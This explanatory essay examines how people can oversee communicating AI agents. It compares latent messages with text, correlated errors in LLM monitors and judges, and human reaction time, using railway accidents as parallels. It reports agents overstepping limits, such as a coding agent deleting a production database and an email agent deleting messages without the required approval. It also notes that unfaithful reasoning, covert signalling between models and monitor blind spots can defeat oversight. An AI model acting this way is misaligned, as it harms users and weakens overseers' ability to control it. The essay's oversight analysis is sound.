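The main drawback of text is the computation it requires. The sending model has to generate its message one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the receiving model then has to process all of it. Liu estimates that this roughly doubles the computation needed to generate the message. Text also omits much of what the sender computed. Before choosing each token, a model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, but the message contains only the one it chose.

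A token chosen from a vocabulary of size *V* carries at most log₂ *V* bits of information, which is 15 bits for about 33,000 tokens and 17 bits for about 131,000. A hidden state, the list of numbers that a layer of the model computes for one token, typically has at least 4,096 entries. Liu estimates that its raw capacity is over 40,000 bits, which is 1,000 to 10,000 times what a token can carry.

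That comparison makes text look worse than it is. It compares the most that one token can convey with the space needed to store a list of numbers, but taking up more space doesn't necessarily mean conveying more information. A photograph of a shopping list takes up millions of bits and lists the same groceries as the typed version. A message also usually has many tokens. Liu acknowledges both points and notes that a smaller representation can work better than a larger one.

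### Messages without words

In latent communication, one model passes internal numbers to another instead of text. Liu's survey compares 18 works on the subject. Some methods send hidden states, and many send the key-value cache, a model's working record of the text it has read. For each token, every layer computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value. The model uses the keys to find relevant earlier tokens and the values to retrieve what it computed about them. The cache stores both so that the model doesn't have to process the whole text again for every new token.

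Fu, Min and colleagues (2025) linked pairs of models this way in *Cache-to-Cache*. They call the model that supplies information the Sharer and the one that answers the Receiver.

1. Both models read the same question, and each builds its own cache.
2. Software matches the two caches. The models may divide text into tokens differently, so for each of the Receiver's tokens it finds the Sharer's token that covers most of the same characters. It pairs the last layers of the two models, then the second-to-last, and so on backwards.
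3. For each pair of layers, a small neural network called a fuser combines the two caches into an adjustment.
4. A gate at each layer, set during training, either lets the adjustment through or blocks it.
5. The Receiver writes its answer using its own cache plus the adjustments.

At a pair of layers, the Receiver uses *R* + *F*(*R*, *S*), where *R* is its own cache, *S* is the other model's cache, and *F*(*R*, *S*) is the output of the fuser and gate. Training changes the fusers and gates but not the models.

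In the main tests, the Receiver was a very small model from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen family. It answered multiple-choice questions with help from each of three Sharers. Average accuracy was 3.1 to 5.4 percentage points higher than when the Sharer wrote its analysis as text. Fu and colleagues give an average speed-up of 2.5 times, but it was 1.5 times with one Sharer and 14.4 times with another, which often did not follow its instructions and wrote at great length. In one typical setting, the text method took 1.6 seconds per question, of which the Sharer spent 1.3 writing about 80 tokens. Combining the caches instead took 0.45 seconds in total, including 0.09 for the combining itself.

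Those 80 tokens were also the part a person could have read. Fu and colleagues found cases in which the Sharer misinterpreted the question and led the Receiver to a wrong answer. If the Sharer sends its analysis as text, someone can look for the mistake there. A cache contains only numbers, which one Receiver can use through a fuser trained for that pair of models. Every signaller, by contrast, knows the railway's standard vocabulary. Fu and colleagues suggest that sending caches could improve privacy by exposing less content, but it would also hide that content from the company's own staff.

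The method is unlikely to replace text between companies soon. Developers need access to the inside of both models, and A2A is designed for suppliers that keep their agents' workings private. Sending a cache can also be slow. Liu points out that the time saved has to exceed the time spent setting up the transfer, sending the cache and fitting the data into the receiving model. Sending a 100-megabyte cache over a connection that carries 100 megabits a second would take 8 seconds, far longer than the Sharer needed to write its 80 tokens. Latent communication is more attractive within one company, between agents on the same machine.

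### Does the receiver use the message?

The exchange adds computation, which might improve the second model's answers whatever the message contains, so better answers don't prove that the model used the message. Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, separated the two effects by swapping messages. In the method they studied, which differs from Cache-to-Cache, one agent passes its cache to the next. They used Qwen models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, and compared the receiver's accuracy with no message, with the message for the problem at hand, and with a message of similar length the sender had produced for another problem.

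| Test | Model size | Total change from the message, in percentage points | Change with another problem's message | Further change with the right message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 4 billion | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
| Competition mathematics | 8 billion | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |
| School word problems | 4 billion | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| School word problems | 8 billion | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |

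On competition mathematics, more than half of the smaller model's gain remained when the message was about the wrong problem, so much of the benefit seems to have come from receiving a message at all, whatever it said. On the school problems, the same model's total barely changed because two larger effects nearly cancelled out. Receiving a message at all did harm, but the right message helped compared with a wrong one.

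The samples were small. The 15-point gain represents nine more correct answers out of 60, and the 95% confidence interval for the 6.67 points that depended on the right message runs from 0.42 to 12.50. For the larger model, the corresponding interval includes zero on this test. Still, the results show that a company can't determine from a higher score whether its agents are exchanging useful information. It can test this by swapping messages, but only on average over many problems. A supervisor still couldn't learn what any particular message will cause, as they could by reading a legible one.

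### What agents leave out

Readable text may also omit the fact that matters. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) gives the example of two agents checking a delivery. One knows which of two equally likely connectors the customer ordered, and the other knows which one arrived. If each reports only the probability that the connectors match, both correctly report 50% and neither learns anything. They can find out whether the connectors match by telling each other the types.

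Chu and Shen tested this with 60 combinations of orders and products. When the agents exchanged only probabilities, software combined them into the right answer in 44 cases. When a fixed rule passed on the specifications themselves, a model that read them was right in all 60. Both Qwen models in the test had reported exactly the right probabilities, so the errors came from what the format left out, and a person reading the reports would have found nothing wrong with them.

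Agents can also send the wrong facts because they don't know what the other agent needs. In another test, one agent held a repair manual and the other held an error code. With a limit of 64 tokens, sending as much of the manual as would fit led to 74 correct answers out of 100. When the second agent sent its code first, both Qwen models got all 100 right. But Gemma, a small model from Google, left out the code in 32 of 50 exchanges.

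Software packed the manual's yes-or-no entries into a shorter string of digits and letters, and Qwen then answered all 50 sampled questions correctly without needing to make a request first. The string is text, but a person could not interpret it without knowing the order of the entries. With a manual of 1,024 entries, the larger Qwen model got only 22 of 25 answers right, even though it received the whole table. It got all 25 right when Chu and Shen gave it more room to reason.

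These were artificial tasks with fairly small models. Chu and Shen also cite HiddenBench, a broader test of 15 models, in which groups of agents that each had different information reached 30.1% accuracy, while a single agent with all the information reached 80.7%. At the irrigation company, a message such as "the pumps are probably compatible" should prompt the employee to ask for the voltage.

### Should agents keep to text?

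Liu recommends ordinary language for messages that people need to review or that cross between organisations, and latent communication for closely linked agents whose intermediate messages no user needs to see. This assumes developers can tell in advance which messages nobody will need, but after a bad order, the company may want to read an intermediate message.

One compromise is to send a short text summary along with the internal numbers. Cryptography can prove that the two belong together and that nobody has altered them, but not that the summary describes the numbers correctly. Liu warns that a sender with a valid signature may still transmit something harmful.

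Text may have the same weakness, because a model's written reasoning may not describe the computation behind its decision. Researchers have tested this by giving models sample questions whose correct answer is always option A. The models begin to favour A on new questions, and they usually justify that choice in writing without mentioning the pattern. Models may also be able to signal to one another through text that looks ordinary to a person.

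This reply weakens the case for relying on explanations, but not the case for text as a whole. An order for 500 pumps at €200 has the same effect whatever led the agent to send it, and the employee can compare it with the stock and the budget. The agent's explanation matters more when she wants to predict what it will do next, and there she should be more doubtful. Developers can test an explanation much as Zhang and Emu tested caches, by changing only the stated reason and seeing whether the decision changes. Switching to internal numbers would remove the explanation rather than make it more faithful.

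### Whether anyone reads them

Even clear and truthful messages may be too numerous to read. Suppose the company's agents exchange 2,000 messages a day, averaging 150 words each. At 250 words a minute, reading all 300,000 words would take 20 hours. If the employee has one hour, she can read 5% of the messages, and if nothing marks a single harmful message, she has a 95% chance of missing it. She also cannot read what the supplier's agent sends to its own subcontractors, and the records of one order may be scattered across several companies.

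Train drivers don't read every message either. Under ETCS Level 2, they see only how a message affects their speed. The onboard computer can work this out exactly because each part of the message has a fixed definition.

The purchasing system could do the same with an order. If the item, unit, quantity and price are in separate fields with fixed definitions, the system can display a line such as "This will buy 500 crates of ten pumps for €1,000,000" before sending the order, and the employee would notice the extra zero. The agents could still use free text for questions and unusual requests, as Tyler's signalmen would have kept their talking instrument, as long as that text could not change the order. If the quantity appears only in a paragraph of English, the company would need another language model to summarize the order for the employee, and that model might misread the paragraph in the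 same way as the supplier's agent.

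## Whether the check is independent of the thing it checks

Suppose the company does use another language model to summarize the order, and the model takes "500 units" to mean 500 pumps when the supplier counts in crates of ten. If the purchasing agent has already made the same mistake, the employee sees a mistaken order and a mistaken summary that agree.

The summary is not an independent check, because the misunderstanding it should reveal also affects the summary itself. Engineers call a fault that disables both a function and the check on it a common-cause failure. These failures are hard to notice because the check still agrees with the thing it checks, and people usually find faults when the two disagree. A railway in Wales had such a failure in 2017, which investigators traced to a single part of one computer program.

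### Seven missing speed restrictions

The Cambrian lines run from Shrewsbury to Aberystwyth and Pwllheli on the Welsh coast. Since 2011 they have used ETCS Level 2, so temporary speed restrictions reach the driver's display by radio, with no signs for them beside the track. Seven were in force in October 2017, all on the coast line to Pwllheli. Each slowed trains before a level crossing to give people time to see a train coming and get across.

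Signallers at Machynlleth typed the restrictions into a terminal. A server passed them to the radio block centre, which kept them in volatile memory, the kind that loses its contents when a computer restarts. After a restart, the server had to send them again. Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) reconstructed what happened on the night of 19 October. RAIB's *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019) gives this sequence:

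1. Just after 11 pm, equipment on a train at Machynlleth requested part of a movement authority that it had already given up and that now belonged to another train. The radio block centre restarted, which was its programmed safe response to such a conflict. Restarts like this happened 10 to 12 times a year.
2. The restart erased the restrictions. The server should have sent them again, but did not.
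3. The signallers' procedure was to compare the restrictions on the terminal with a printed list kept beside it. The terminal showed all seven as loaded.
4. The button for returning the radio block centre to service became active, although the server should have blocked it if the data were inconsistent. Trains started running again at about 11.19 pm.

The next morning, three trains travelled over the affected line without their drivers reporting a problem. Shortly after ten o'clock, the fourth train, the 8.52 from Machynlleth to Pwllheli, ran at about 80 km/h through a 30 km/h restriction near Barmouth. A train covers 200 metres in 24 seconds at 30 km/h but in 9 seconds at 80, so anyone starting to cross would have had far less time than the railway intended. Nobody was hurt. According to RAIB's interim report, *Loss of speed restrictions on the Cambrian line* (2018), the driver mentioned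 the missing restrictions in a conversation with the signaller. A technician then found that no train on the Cambrian lines was receiving them.

### One thread behind the upload and the screen

The printed list was correct, but the screen was out of date. The server's program had several threads, which are parts that run side by side. One thread handled the link to the radio block centre, another handled the link to the terminal, and the "Operation thread" carried data between them in both directions. The Operation thread supplied the restrictions for the radio block centre. It also compared the data that came back with what the signallers had entered, and updated the terminal if anything had changed.

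When this thread stopped, so did the upload and the screen updates. The terminal kept displaying the data from before the restart, with green flags indicating that every restriction was in force. Each of the two links had a failure alarm, but both links were still working, and nothing monitored the thread between them.

A corrupted entry in the server's database probably stopped the thread. RAIB could not be certain, because staff had overwritten some of the logs while restoring the service. The railway had a standby server in case the main one broke down, but the standby copied the main server's database every five seconds, so it would have copied the corrupted entry too.

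The one visible clue was how the flags came back after a restart. They normally disappeared and came back one by one, but in RAIB's laboratory tests of this fault, they all came back at once. The signallers' procedure did not require them to watch for the difference.

### Why the designers relied on the signallers

European standards grade safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from SIL 1 to SIL 4, the strictest. For the radio block centre, SIL 4 meant a tolerable rate of one dangerous failure in a billion hours, or about one in 114,000 years of continuous running. Its designers built it to that level but built the server only to SIL 2. The supplier, Ansaldo STS, counted on the signallers' check to make up the difference.

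This check could work only if the data reached the screen by a different path from the upload. Neither the system requirements nor the software requirements included this condition. RAIB thought the programmers in Spain, who worked from specifications prepared in France, probably didn't know that the paths had to be separate.

The design also passed an outside review. Lloyd's Register Rail, the independent safety assessor, raised its most serious category of comment because it had not seen a full independent assessment of the French version that the Welsh one was based on. Ansaldo STS sent it a review by the French railway, SNCF, and the assessor closed the comment. But the French system was still unfinished, and its designers later changed how it stored temporary restrictions.

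On the high-speed line between Paris and Strasbourg, track maintenance staff enter the restrictions, and they work in a different place from the signallers. With volatile memory, the signallers would have had to ask those staff to verify the restrictions after every restart. The designers therefore moved the restrictions to non-volatile memory, which keeps its contents, so there was nothing to reload or verify. The same change in Wales would have prevented the incident, but Ansaldo STS considered it unnecessary because the signallers were already checking the screen.

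### How much a shared fault matters

Let *q* be the probability that the data are wrong, and *m* the probability that the check misses wrong data. If the check is independent, the probability of an undetected error is *qm*. Suppose instead that a share *b* of the faults that make the data wrong also prevent the check from detecting the error. All of those errors go undetected, along with a share *m* of the others, so the probability becomes *q*(*b* + (1 − *b*)*m*).

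With *q* = 0.001, *m* = 0.01 and *b* = 0.1, it rises about elevenfold, from 0.00001 to 0.000109. These numbers are illustrative, as are those in the table, which assumes a million messages, 1,000 of them wrong.

| Type of check | Undetected errors |
|---|---|
| Independent; misses 1% | 10 |
| Blind to 10% of faults; misses 1% of the rest | 109 |
| Blind to 10% of faults; misses 0.1% of the rest | 101 |
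| Two checks, both blind to the same 10%; each independently misses 1% of the rest | 100 |
| Blind to 5% of faults; misses 1% of the rest | 60 |

Halving the shared faults removes about 50 of the 109 errors, while making the check ten times better at catching the other faults, or adding another check with the same blind spot, removes fewer than ten. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) describes the same limit for language models that check one another and calls it a "blind-spot ceiling".

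The value of *b* depends on the type of fault. When the thread had stopped, the signallers' check could never reveal the fault, but when the thread was running, signallers could still notice a mistyped restriction. Engineers can find *b* only by tracing each possible cause to see whether it also affects the check.

The drivers did have an independent check, because they received weekly notices that listed the restrictions and did not depend on the server. But the check worked poorly, and three of the four drivers reported nothing. RAIB noted that staff rely heavily on the speeds shown in the cab, which may override what they remember from the notices.

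### Agents that check agents

The employee cannot read 2,000 messages a day, but another language model can. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "AI oversight" for having models evaluate and supervise other models. How well such a monitor can replace a human reader depends largely on how many mistakes it shares with the agent it reviews.

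*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so random choices among them would have matched 33% of the time. Some wrong options may be more tempting, to people as well as to models. But the more accurate two models were, the more their errors matched, even if they came from different companies.

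A model is a lenient judge of models that share its errors, because it accepts wrong answers that it would have given itself. Goel and colleagues had models mark one another's answers to questions. A large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct, and 67% of a Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of questions like these, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. All nine judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers adjusted for the models' accuracy.

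Using a panel of models helps less than it might seem, because their errors are correlated. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven companies whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. A panel of *k* judges is equivalent to *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*) independent votes, where *φ* is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Kohli measured *φ* at 0.391, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges with the same accuracy.

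Errors were only slightly more correlated between two models from the same company than between two from different companies. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Many of the sentences were ambiguous, so some of the "errors" were only disagreements with most people. But on a test with fixed correct answers, the panel was still worth only 2.0 votes. Kohli estimated that panels of people were worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes, though these panels were simulated from the pooled human answers.

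*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models' errors were correlated with those of a different kind of automated judge, even when each language model was replaced with a more advanced one from the same company.

### Models that review their own work

The overlap should be greatest when a model checks itself. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers without seeing which model had written them. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other models did, by an average of 1.22 places.

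That result cannot show which judge was right. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used requirements that ordinary software could check, such as whether a text contained commas. When an output failed a requirement, some models were over 50% more likely to mark it as passing if they had written it themselves. A majority vote among five models from different families reduced this bias but did not eliminate it.

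Self-preference may be weaker than earlier studies suggested. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) reproduced four well-known studies and attributed an average of 89.6% of the measured effect to the judges' uncertainty about the answers rather than to favouritism. But even without favouritism, a reviewer that is unsure about the same orders as the irrigation company's purchasing agent may approve the agent's mistakes.

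### A manager built on the same model

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small shop in the company's offices run by Claudius, an agent that was a modified version of its model Claude. The shop lost money at first, partly because staff talked Claudius into discounts and free items. Anthropic then added a manager agent, Seymour Cash, which used the same underlying model. The manager set sales targets and told Claudius to get its approval for all financial decisions.

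Discounts fell by about 80%, and the number of items given away halved. The manager refused more than a hundred requests to treat customers leniently, but it approved about eight times as many. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both cost the shop an item's full price, whereas a discount costs only part of it. Anthropic concluded that the shop may have started making money despite the manager, which shared many of the shopkeeper's "deficiencies and blind spots".

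In one case, an engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Neither the shopkeeper agent nor the manager agent objected, and the manager drafted terms for 400 pounds. Another employee then pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts, and the manager cancelled the plan. The manager's approval had added no protection, because the manager had missed the same problem as the shopkeeper.

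Project Vend was not a controlled experiment, because Anthropic also changed the models, tools and instructions. It did not report how many of the manager's approvals were mistakes. The agents were also easy to fool. Wall Street Journal reporters who tested the shop in their newsroom were able to "stage a boardroom coup against an AI chief executive", as one of them wrote in an account republished by To Vima.

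Requiring Claudius to follow procedures helped more than the manager did. Claudius had to look up both the price and the delivery time with its research tools before quoting either. The underlying model was the same, but its answers now depended on information from outside the conversation.

### Different models or different data

*Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the benefit of using a different model with the benefit of using different data. In a simulation, small language models proposed actions such as restarting a failed job or changing a database, and two automated checks had to approve each action. Some of the data were out of date, so an action could look safe when it wasn't. The table gives the share of 849 unsafe actions that both checks approved.

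| | Both checks use the same data source | One check uses an independent source |
|---|---|---|
| Same model for both checks | 74.2% | 33.3% |
| Different models | 62.9% | 22.9% |

Changing the data source helped much more than changing the model. The difference was largest in cases like the Cambrian one, where a single outdated source fed both checks. In those cases, two different models approved 81.7% of unsafe actions when they shared the source and 7.3% when one of them read an independent source. When every source was out of date, they still approved 41.4%.

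Repeating a check did not help. Unsafe actions went ahead in 33.2% of all cases with one check by one model, and in 33.3% with a majority vote of three checks by that model on the same data. By contrast, *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), a proposal for making business agents reliable, assumes that errors in repeated calls to a model are independent if each call uses a different random seed.

The exact percentages would not carry over to the irrigation company, because Zheng and colleagues chose how often the data went out of date and used small checking models that were often wrong. One model rejected 63% of the safe actions when it read the independent source. A separate source helps only if the checker can interpret it. In a separate test with financial tables, independent data gave no advantage because the models were too poor at judging the answers.

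Models may also fail to check whether their sources are independent. *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools* (2026) tested models that investigated cyberattacks with several tools, some of which gave corrupted results. When the models accepted a corrupted result, 95% of their explanations cited the number of tools that agreed. Zheng and colleagues recommend labelling all data with their origin and treating checks that share an origin as one. By that rule, two stock reports from the same database would count as one piece of evidence.

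Origins are harder to trace across companies. A2A lets a supplier keep its model private, so the irrigation company may not know whether its monitor runs on the same model as the supplier's agent. Simon French, the chief inspector at RAIB, described a similar difficulty after the Cambrian incident. He said that digital systems often consist of "black boxes" and that it can be hard to know how each one might fail, particularly if a railway buys it off the shelf.

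Some checks need no language model. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) describes a robot that stacks blocks according to plans written by GPT-4. Separate software approves a plan only if it obeys the rules and reaches the goal, so the robot never carries out an invalid plan. A spending limit in the ordering system works the same way. It doesn't rely on the purchasing agent's understanding, but it enforces only the rule someone has written, and it works only if the price in the order is correct.

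### Whether an imperfect monitor is worth having

A monitor with blind spots may still catch far more mistakes than a person who has time to read only a few of the messages. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that the monitor misses 30% of the purchasing agent's mistakes because it shares the agent's blind spots, and misses 5% of the rest. It then catches 0.7 × 0.95, or 66.5%, of the mistakes. If the mistakes could be anywhere in the messages, an employee who can read only 5% of them catches at most about 5% of the mistakes. On these assumptions, rejecting the monitor because it isn't independent would make the company less safe.

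Showing her only the messages that the monitor had flagged would be a different mistake, because she would never see the errors that the monitor and the purchasing agent had in common. She should spend some of her hour on a random sample of the messages that the monitor passed. Because harmful messages are rare, the company could also create faulty orders in a test system and count how many the monitor approves, to get a rough estimate of *b*, at least for the faults it had thought of.

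### What an agent's summary can tell its user

The easiest way to keep the employee informed is to have the purchasing agent write her a daily summary, such as "Ordered 500 pumps at €200 each, for delivery by 1 March". This can reveal a bad decision. If the agent had ordered 5,000 pumps because it expected a busy spring, she would see the number and could object. But if the agent had misunderstood the supplier's units, its summary would repeat the mistake, because the summary, like the signallers' screen, depends on the thing it is supposed to check.

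An agent can also be wrong about what it has done. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) examined cases in which a tool carries out an action but returns an error or no answer. An agent that tries again may place an order twice and report only one. Agents were more reliable when software checked whether the action had taken effect before they retried it. The purchasing system could look up the supplier's list of open orders before resending an order.

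The employee therefore needs evidence that has not passed through the purchasing agent. If the supplier sends its confirmation directly to her, she can catch a duplicate order or a changed quantity. "500 units" would still be ambiguous, but the total price would show that the order was for crates. Neither the agent's summary nor the supplier's confirmation can show whether the stock database is correct, but counting the pumps in the warehouse can.

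The Cambrian control centre adopted checks of this kind soon after the incident. At first, staff had to enter the restrictions by hand after every restart and send out a test train before resuming normal service. Later they used a separate data logger to verify the upload, and maintenance staff checked daily that trains were receiving the restrictions. In a letter from the rail regulator, *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line*, Stewart (2024) recorded RAIB's recommendation for a permanent technical fix as closed.

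A test train is a strong check because it tests the whole path from the control centre to the driver's display without relying on reports from the computers in between. The irrigation company could do something similar by ordering one unit from a new supplier and seeing whether a pump or a crate arrives, but with delivery in three weeks, that would delay the main order. It could instead count the pumps when the lorry arrives, but by then the supplier would already have shipped all 5,000.

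## Whether there is time to step in

An independent check can still come too late, as counting the pumps after delivery would. It prevents harm only if someone completes it while there is still time to step in.

To step in, a person has to notice what is happening, recognise that the automation is wrong, decide what to do, and act early enough for the system to respond before harm occurs. Once a train is closer to an obstacle than its stopping distance, the driver can only reduce the speed of the impact. For AI agents, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes measuring how long a person takes to acknowledge a handover, how long they take to gain competent control, and what the agent does in the meantime.

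### Two trains that stopped near Rosslyn

On the Washington Metro in 2005, equipment normally drove the trains while an operator in the cab watched. On 7 June, trains were queuing in the tunnel between Foggy Bottom and Rosslyn stations. One of them stopped inside a track circuit that failed to detect it, so the equipment kept sending speed commands to the train behind. According to the NTSB's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010), the second operator saw the train ahead, realised his own was not slowing and pressed the stop button. He estimated that he stopped 50 feet short of it. When the queue moved up, his train stopped in the same circuit and also went undetected. The next operator used the emergency brake and stopped about 20 feet short of his train.

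A train that brakes *t* seconds later stops farther along the track by its speed multiplied by *t*. At an assumed 30 mph, or 44 feet per second, a half-second delay would have used up the last 20 feet.

The first operator thought he had a problem with his speed commands. He needed to know only that his train should have been slowing and wasn't, not that a track circuit had failed. The Metro recognised the fault partly by luck, when an engineer working on another problem overheard someone mention the emergency braking. Engineers then replaced the circuit's components and introduced a better test for such faults.

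### How a train disappeared at Fort Totten

On 17 June 2009, a crew replaced part of a 738-foot track circuit near Fort Totten station. Normally, a transmitter in this type of circuit sends a signal through the rails to a receiver. A train's wheels divert the signal, so the equipment treats the track as occupied when the receiver gets nothing. In this circuit, an unwanted oscillation in the transmitter leaked through the equipment rack to the receiver, which detected it as the real signal, so the track appeared empty even with a train standing on it. The test introduced after Rosslyn would have exposed the fault, but none of the six staff investigators interviewed knew about the test, according to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2010).

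For five days the circuit missed almost every train that crossed it. An undetected train received no speed commands, which its equipment treated as an order to stop. But each train had enough momentum to coast into the next circuit, where it was detected again.

On 22 June, one operator was driving by hand and entered the circuit at about 25 mph because of congestion. His train stopped entirely inside it. The train behind, in automatic mode, had also stopped, but about 17 seconds later the equipment commanded it to accelerate to 55 mph. Less than a minute after that, it hit the stationary train, killing nine people, including the operator of the moving train. Investigators found that she had applied the emergency brake.

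### What three seconds cost

The NTSB ran a sight test with similar trains and found that the operator would have had a partial view of the stationary train from 1,180 feet and a full view, with both red marker lights, from 470 feet. Investigators calculated that if the operator had braked as soon as the train was in full view, the moving train would have hit it at about 24 mph, or at about 44 mph if the operator had braked three seconds later.

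The standard braking formula shows why. A train that starts at speed *v*₀ and brakes at a constant deceleration *a* over a distance *d* ends at speed *v*, where *v*² = *v*₀² − 2*ad*. The train carried no data recorder, so its actual speed is uncertain, and this calculation uses the commanded 55 mph (80.7 feet per second) for *v*₀. To slow to 24 mph (35.2 feet per second) over 470 feet, the train must decelerate at (80.7² − 35.2²)/(2 × 470), or about 5.6 feet per second squared. In a three-second delay the train covers 242 feet, leaving 228 feet for braking. The formula then gives an impact speed of 43 mph, close to the investigators' 44.

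| Emergency brake applied | Distance left | Calculated impact speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 seconds before full view | 580 feet | 0; the train just stops in time |
| At full view | 470 feet | 24 mph |
| 1 second after | 389 feet | 32 mph |
| 2 seconds after | 309 feet | 38 mph |
| 3 seconds after | 228 feet | 43 mph |

On these assumptions, the operator's last chance to prevent the collision had passed before she could see the whole train. Damage to the cars suggested an impact at 49 mph, which would mean that she braked about 120 feet before the point of impact, about four seconds after the whole train came into view. The investigators could not determine her reaction time.

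The operator had a partial view of the stopped train earlier, from 1,180 feet, about 7.4 seconds before her train would have reached the last point at which braking could prevent the collision. But part of a train seen around a curve does not look stationary, and trains on this line often ran close together. She had no reason to act until she recognised both that the train ahead had stopped and that her own equipment was not going to brake.

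Her experience would have led her to expect that it would. She regularly worked in the rush hour, when the equipment often stopped trains to keep them apart. A passenger recalled her announcing a train ahead, which she could not have seen from where they had stopped. When her train moved off again, she probably assumed the other one had gone. An operator who trusted the equipment less might have braked sooner, but one who made an emergency stop at every partial view of a train would often have stopped when there was no danger.

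### Five days and 8,000 alarms

The Metro as a whole had five days to notice the fault. Its control centre's software displayed an alarm when a track circuit's reports did not fit those of its neighbours. Each week it displayed about 5,000 alarms for circuits that seemed occupied without a train and 3,000 for circuits that seemed empty when they should not have been, an average of one every 76 seconds. About 100 of the system's 3,000 circuits produced most of these alarms. The Metro classed them as minor, and the software deleted any that nobody acknowledged within a minute.

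The NTSB concluded that so many alarms would have desensitised the controllers, and that they could not have been expected to foresee the collision. The installation crew had also reported that the circuit was flickering between occupied and empty. The maintenance centre opened a work order that morning, but nobody acted on it.

After Rosslyn, engineers had written a program to search past data for trains that disappeared, and recommended running it once a month. A Metro manager later found no records of the monthly analyses. Even a monthly search could have missed a fault that was five days old. The data that revealed the fault were available throughout, but somebody had to look at them before a train stopped where the system could not detect it.

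### Agents that finished first

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the main database and backups of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. The agent did this with a single command to Railway, a cloud hosting company. The deletion took nine seconds, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), and caused a 30-hour outage. Even someone watching the screen would have had almost no chance to recognise the mistake and stop it.

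In another case, the user noticed in time to save some of her data. Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, had told an agent called OpenClaw to ask before acting on her email, but it began deleting messages without asking. She could not stop it from her phone and ran to her computer "like I was defusing a bomb", as Fortune (2026) reported. By then it had deleted hundreds of emails, according to the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026). Like the operator at Fort Totten, she had reason to trust the automation, which had worked well on a test inbox for weeks, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*.

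These two striking cases don't show how often agents act too fast for people to step in. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives a broader picture of the company's coding agent. The agent typically worked for about 45 seconds before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted, but its longest turns lasted more than 45 minutes. New users let it act without approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they were monitoring the agent and stepping in when necessary. Monitoring can work when a mistake develops over several minutes, but users can't step in soon enough when a single command does all the damage.

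### The pump order against the clock

Suppose the purchasing agent and the supplier's agent exchange a message every two seconds and need eight messages to complete an order. The second message, at four seconds, shows that the supplier counts in crates of ten. The confirmation arrives at 16 seconds. If the confirmation commits the company to buying, the employee has 12 seconds to step in.

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) timed 80 volunteers as they approved or refused actions proposed by an agent, including purchases. Volunteers who saw only a short description took a median of 16.3 seconds and approved 55% of the unsafe requests. Those who also saw the original instructions, the relevant history and a statement of what the action would cause took 33.2 seconds and approved 24%. Each group had only 20 people, and half of the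 requests were unsafe, a far higher share than most workplaces would see.

If the employee is already watching and takes 33 seconds, she reaches her decision 21 seconds after the confirmation. Even if she took only 16 seconds, she would finish four seconds too late. In practice she may not look for hours. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), a study of people who review code written by agents, found that the median time before a review rose from 3.9 hours in reviewers' early work to 13.5 hours later. The reviewers also approved a larger share of the code. The longer delay may reflect a backlog rather than closer reading.

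But suppose the supplier accepts cancellations until it dispatches the pumps 18 hours later. The window is then almost 18 hours, whether the agents took 16 seconds or 16 minutes.

### Actions that can be undone

An action is reversible if someone can undo its effects within a known time and at an acceptable cost. Whether that is possible often depends on the other company. The employee can step in after a reversible action, but needs time to step in before an irreversible one.

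| Action by the purchasing agent | Can the company undo it? | When the employee needs time |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for a quotation | Little or nothing to undo | Usually not needed |
| Order standard pumps | Yes, until dispatch | After the order, if someone checks it |
| Order custom-made pumps | Not once production starts | Before the order |
| Pay the supplier | Only if the supplier returns the money | Before the payment |
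| Reveal the highest price the company would pay | No | Before the message |

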